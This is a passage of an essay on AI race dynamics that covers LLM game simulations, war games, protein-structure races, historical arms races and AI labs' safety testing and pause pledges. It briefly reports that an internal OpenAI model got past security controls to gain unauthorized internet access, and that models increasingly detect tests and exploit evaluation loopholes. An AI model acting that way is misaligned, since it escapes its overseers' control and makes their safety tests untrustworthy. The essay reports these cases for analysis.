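GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, but the human players mostly responded to their opponent's last move, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the risk ceiling was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the evolutionary prediction than the human players' choices were. People also varied much more from one another than most of the models did across repeated runs. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, people appeared in all eleven groups, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three.

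The study also had two of the models play against copies of themselves in larger races. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as competitors were added, and the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

A model can also give a valid answer without understanding the game. In a test of this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven in the comparison, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. However, it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The larger models may do better, but they would need similar checks before anyone could treat their choices as strategy.

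Wording also had large effects. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected Qwen's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did. Telling a model how much risk its company's executive would accept had an even larger effect. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one. Among people, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to unsafe play.

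These results are therefore weak evidence about people and even weaker evidence about firms. A prompt can make the same model play recklessly or carefully, so the outcome of a simulated race may mostly reflect how its designers wrote the prompt. The game also leaves out firms' investors, regulators and employees, who disagree with one another. Simulations could still be an inexpensive way to find confusing instructions before running an experiment on people.

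### War games

War games let players do things that the models leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours. The facilitators say that players knew more about AI risk in the later years. They also noticed that even American players found it difficult to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

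An elicitation expert questioned three senior facilitators about what they had seen, and the findings are their judgments. They report that companies usually raced each other. Companies emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, so their safety level was private information that they misrepresented. Players also often cheated after agreeing to slow down, and a government usually had to impose agreements.

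Espionage was one of the most common events. Teams stole the weights of AI models (the numbers that make up a trained system) or the secrets of how rivals had built them. Most of the formal models described so far assume that the gap between rivals is fixed or changes only through their own work. A theft can close the gap suddenly, and in the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its lead has shrunk reduces its safety testing.

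The games also often ended differently from the models. Several teams tended to reach transformative AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. Races also tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The one-shot models cannot represent how a developer might respond to the threat of such an attack, either by hurrying to deploy before it comes or by holding back to avoid provoking it.

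It is unclear how much weight these patterns deserve. The facilitators describe them with words such as "often" and "generally" instead of counts, and people tend to remember dramatic sessions best. The game also begins with conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The players' behavior is therefore hardly independent evidence that governments and companies will race.

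### Testing hidden capability directly

Experiments best support the predictions that people act sooner when they have rivals and that the players with the most to gain from acting early usually act first. Yoder and Haynes's experiment with students adds some evidence on trust. None of these studies compares races where players know each other's capability with races where they do not, so the central dispute about secrecy remains untested. They also do not test how luck changes the effect of secrecy, or Hopenhayn and Squintani's prediction that firms will settle for worse inventions as a secret race goes on.

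An experiment could use the rules of the 2016 model almost unchanged, with both players losing their earnings if a disaster occurs. In some pairs, each player would know both players' capabilities, in others only their own, and in the rest neither.

The experimenter should run the experiment with two sets of payoffs and capabilities. In the model, secrecy makes disasters rarer when enmity is 1 and the capability spread is 2, but more common when both values are half as large. General caution or a dislike of secrecy would probably not produce this reversal. The model also predicts individual choices. With an enmity of 1, a player with a capability of 0.8 should choose a safety level of 0.40 if it knows only its own capability, 0.20 if it sees that its rival has a capability of 0.6, and 0.70 if it sees that its rival has a capability of only 0.1.

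With the larger values, each group would need about 530 races to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the predicted difference in disasters. Comparing the winners' safety levels instead would need about 200, because an unsafe system can avoid disaster by luck in a single race. Both figures assume that people follow the equilibrium exactly. Real players would be less consistent, so the experiment should be larger or have each person play many races. Fernández Domingos and Han had 172 pairs across all three of their groups.

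Another group could test how players respond to a perceived race. Each player would receive a report on whether its rival was close, and would know that the report was right 80 percent of the time. If a quarter of rivals were really close, 43 percent of the reports of a close rival would be false. The experimenter could then compare players in the same true position who had received different reports, without deceiving anyone. Before choosing a safety level, players would estimate the probability that their rival was close, which would help separate mistaken beliefs about the rival from poor responses to correct beliefs.

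## Evidence from real races

Real races have higher stakes than laboratory games, but almost nobody has recorded how much testing the racers gave up. The best exception is in biology, where a public archive holds quality measures for each finished project.

### Scientists who fear being beaten

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams can't see each other's progress, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein extend the model of secret breakthroughs by Bobtcheff and colleagues by letting teams choose how hard to try to start a project. Important projects attract more teams, so each team has more reason to fear being beaten and spends less time on its work. A larger prize therefore shortens the work indirectly, by drawing in rivals, whereas in the earlier testing formula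 it did not change how long a developer tested.

If the model is right, scientists should rush their work most on the most important proteins. Hill and Stein test this with the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit finished structures. It shows how long a team took to go from experimental data to a finished structure, and how well the structure fits the data. Researchers cannot manipulate one of its quality measures, resolution. To measure importance, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only features that a biologist could see before starting, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. The main analysis covers 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

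Important projects (those at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) had about a 10 percent chance of ending in a race between teams, compared with 6 percent for unimportant ones (those at the 10th percentile). Ordinary labs also finished important projects about two and a half months sooner than unimportant ones, out of a typical 1.8 years, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse.

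Controlling for the size and complexity of the protein, in case important proteins are harder to study, reduces the quality gap by only about a tenth. Among projects led by the same scientist, a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remains, but the difference in time shrinks to about a month and a half and is no longer statistically significant.

The most useful check compares ordinary labs with structural-genomics groups, which face less pressure to publish first. These publicly funded teams try to map as many protein shapes as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If structures of important proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to map, quality should fall with importance as much in these groups as in ordinary labs. The table applies the study's estimates to the same two levels of importance.

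| Important project compared with an unimportant one | Ordinary labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The genomics groups spend more time on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while ordinary labs spend less. The genomics groups finish sooner at every level of importance, by more than a year on average, but partly because they rarely write a paper before depositing a structure. On unimportant proteins, the two kinds of team do work of similar quality.

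Hill and Stein regard the difference of about 0.4 standard deviations as a conservative estimate of the effect of competition. Genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first, in which case the subtraction removes part of the real effect. But the estimate could be too high if genomics groups chose the easier proteins from among the important ones, because the controls for size would not fully capture that difference in difficulty.

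A direct comparison gives weaker results. Projects that turned out to have a rival took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein point out that scientists respond to the competition they expect, and that whether a rival later appears is a poor measure of that expectation. They therefore compare human proteins, which attract more teams because of their possible medical uses, with those of other species. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and a difference of that size corresponds to about two months less work and a quality loss of 0.2 standard deviations.

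This method assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition. Taken literally, its estimate implies that quality would fall by seven standard deviations if the chance of a race rose from 0 to 100%. The study calls that an extreme comparison, well outside the range of its data. The estimate may also be so large because human proteins are harder to work with for some other reason, so the comparison with genomics groups is more convincing.

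The study also includes a survey experiment that varies only what scientists believe about their rivals. The 309 structural biologists who took part, about a tenth of those invited, were asked to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, while others read that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on a list of six. The drops were 5 to 10 percent for repeating the main experiments and running extra ones.

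The race here is purely a perceived one, since no rival exists in either version. The same pattern appeared in nearly every field among 8,237 scientists in structural biology and other fields. But the answers concern imaginary projects, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks. The planned time also fell far more than the planned checks, perhaps because scientists would work longer hours or put other projects aside, so a shorter schedule does not prove that they would check less.

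The archive and the survey are good evidence that fear of a hidden rival makes people finish sooner and do worse work. The loss of quality matters in practice, since about 35 percent of the ordinary labs' structures miss a resolution threshold that one researcher proposed for designing drugs. Later teams usually recover most of the lost quality by repeating the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could repeat the work after the worst disasters in the race models. A biologist who publishes a poor structure also doesn't risk her own life, so she lacks one of the reasons for caution that an AI developer has. The size of the effect may therefore be very different in AI.

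### Missiles, satellites and bombs

The historical races that Emery-Xu and colleagues use as illustrations have no comparable record. In most of them, it is easier to show that a government built faster than to show that it tested less.

The missile gap is the clearest case of a perceived race. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

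The case shows that a false belief can speed up an arms program, but it provides little evidence about testing. The evidence is a count of missiles, although Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races to a new technology from competitions to build more of an existing weapon. They call the American strategy risky but don't identify a test that anyone shortened. The false belief cannot explain the whole build-up, because the American arsenal grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 in the four years after the error was discovered. Some of that growth may have come from earlier decisions, but other motives must have mattered.

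Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if Soviet leaders had proved their claims, which they could not do with only four missiles in 1961. But when the Soviet Union demonstrated a real lead by launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up. President Eisenhower had treated speed as a low priority for the American satellite program, and after Sputnik he made it urgent. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958.

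New rockets often failed at the time, so haste may not have caused the failed launch, and the successful satellite flew on a different rocket built by another team. Without a record of which tests the engineers skipped, the case is mainly evidence of faster building. The conclusions also depend on how the cases are classified. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race as having private information and the space race as having public information. But the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, so the Americans learned about Soviet progress in both races from the same launch.

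The first atomic bomb is a better example of fear of a hidden rival. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support nuclear research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. (Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this statement as a letter to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had died in 1945.) Einstein's regret is strong evidence that a mistaken belief helped start the project. It is less clear whether that belief also led scientists to neglect safety.

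The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The calculations showed that this was very unlikely, although Teller and others stayed worried until after the first test, Trinity. The scientists had carried out an important safety check, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it was enough. The German threat cannot explain the decision to go ahead with Trinity in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered in May.

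Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the bomb project to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates were good enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. Spending then rose sharply, reaching 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and scientists stopped publishing important results. This fits the prediction that clearer prospects make a race more intense. But total spending does not show how much went to safety, and publishing less is not the same as testing less for safety. The United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain both the spending and the secrecy.

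Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as their example of secrecy preventing a race. South Africa began its nuclear weapons program in 1971, completed its first bomb in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. (The article calls the first bomb thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simpler weapons that used only fission.) Because the program was secret, rivals did not respond by building weapons of their own. The article classifies this as a race with a small gap, but the adversaries it names are the two superpowers, which were far ahead, so it is unclear who was racing South Africa. South Africa also kept the program secret partly by avoiding public tests, so in this case hiding a capability may have meant less testing.

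Their fourth example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil have stayed out of a race they would clearly lose. But the treaty also offers members civilian nuclear technology, and a country that tried to build a bomb would risk retaliation. Either could explain the restraint, even if the size of the gap between these countries and the leaders had no effect.

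The historical case closest to the models, which the article mentions only briefly, is an anthrax leak from a Soviet biological weapons facility in Sverdlovsk that killed scores of people in 1979 (the article gives the date as 1982). According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists later said that fear of the United States catching up had led them to put performance ahead of safety. The United States had ended its offensive program in 1969, so the Soviets only believed they were in a race. The case has a rival whose activities were hidden, a false belief about that rival, a lower priority for safety and an accident. It is still uncertain whether the lower priority for safety caused the accident, because weapons plants can have accidents without a race, and people who worked in one have a reason to blame outside pressure.

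### How AI developers have tested their systems

Press reports from 2024 and 2025 are the most direct evidence that AI developers have shortened safety tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the final safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers days rather than the months it had once allowed, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said in 2025 that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

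Both explanations could be true. In the earlier timing example, faster tests shortened testing and still made failure less likely. Outsiders would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped, and what those tests would have found, to distinguish better tools from greater haste. The reports describe general pressure to release, but do not show that OpenAI acted on a belief about a particular rival's hidden progress.

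OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. A cautious player in an assurance game would behave this way. The clause applies only after a public release, so a rumor about a secret program would not trigger it, but it could still allow one careless developer to lower the standards of the others.

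According to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 that describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary. Several companies also released models with additional safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies ran the tests and acted on the results, but they still released the models.

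Testing can also get worse without competition. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that spent as much time on testing as before could therefore miss more dangers, so a dangerous system passing its tests does not show that the developer hurried.

### Promises to slow down

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", a qualification that Fudenberg and Koh also quote. The condition matters because a leader can safely praise a pause that he expects never to happen.

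The statements became more specific in September. In an essay published on September 12, Amodei called for common safety standards, international coordination on the pace of progress, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development.

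This sudden agreement fits an assurance game, but it also fits firms that want credit for caution and expect little to change. Product launches continued in early October, when Anthropic released a new small model, OpenAI a new version of ChatGPT, and Google a workplace agent. These launches do not break the promise, since the essay was about improving model capabilities, and a company can sell a cheaper model without advancing the frontier. Outsiders also cannot tell from the launches whether work on the next frontier model has slowed.

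Embedded evaluators, like the resident auditors that Scher proposes, could provide that evidence and also see whether a company had shortened its tests under pressure from a rival. A promise to admit evaluators does not show any of this by itself, and their reports would affect rivals' beliefs only if rivals saw them. The same is true of the safety audits under the voluntary White House Accord, which the companies signed later that month.

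OpenAI's pause in September is firmer evidence of a change in conduct. The company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model got past security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. If so, the pause shows that a developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, which the simplest prisoner's dilemma would not predict.

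But OpenAI paused because of the incident, not because of an agreement or new information about a rival. A company that has just lost control of a model has learned that its system is more dangerous than it thought, and in most of the formal models this makes stopping more attractive. It may also fear lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. The pause is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI trusts its competitors, and the claim about its cost comes from the company itself.

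Anthropic's announcement on November 30 is harder to attribute to an incident. The company said it would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher safety standard before training the model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

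According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was not good enough by January. He also acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

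Of these cases, this delay comes closest to a developer giving up speed for safety while its rivals were free to continue. But nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily tell when pre-training would otherwise have begun or whether engineering problems would have delayed it anyway. The delay is also a weak version of the costly reassurance in Kydd's model, because rivals cannot directly observe the delay or what the developer gave up by it.

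Investors, at least, did not seem to think the delay would be very costly. The Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence, since a broker began recommending the shares on the same day and they joined a major stock index. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing less than two weeks earlier, so it could probably afford a delay more easily than a smaller competitor.

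### Why developers want rules that bind everyone

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model could help build the next one. He argued that only a law could ensure that every developer complied. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new level. They wanted common standards so that companies that took longer to test would not lose out to faster ones. According to UA.News, they did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report, leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits.

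A company would ask for rules like these whether it wanted to test more but feared its rivals or wanted to keep new competitors out. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established firms would shape the rules to protect themselves. The journalist Reed Albergotti, quoted by UA.News, argues that a slower pace would also suit the labs because each new model costs so much more than the last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that a faster race requires, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

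These motives are hard to tell apart because they mostly lead to the same public statements, though they would sometimes lead to different conduct. A developer worried mainly about safety should accept evaluators who can publish embarrassing findings, and should keep spending on tests when no competitor would benefit from seeing it cut them. A developer mainly protecting its market should care more about who has to obey the rules than about what the tests contain. Amodei says that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to define that boundary.

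Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing toward self-improving AI. He had better access than outside critics, but one person's account is not enough to establish how much either company tested or what it would have done without competitors.

The law can also prevent firms from slowing down together. If competitors agreed to delay their products, the authorities might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, and critics called the understanding reached in September a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. Developers could therefore keep racing even if they trusted each other completely and could verify compliance. Better information about rivals would then not be enough to lengthen testing, though a legal exemption or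 a common rule might be.

An American law would still not cover developers in China. International Business Times Australia points out that Amodei's September essay did not settle whether restraint would hold up against the argument that an American pause helps a Chinese lab. An embedded evaluator in California could show that an American developer was keeping its promises, but could not tell that developer how close a Chinese rival was.
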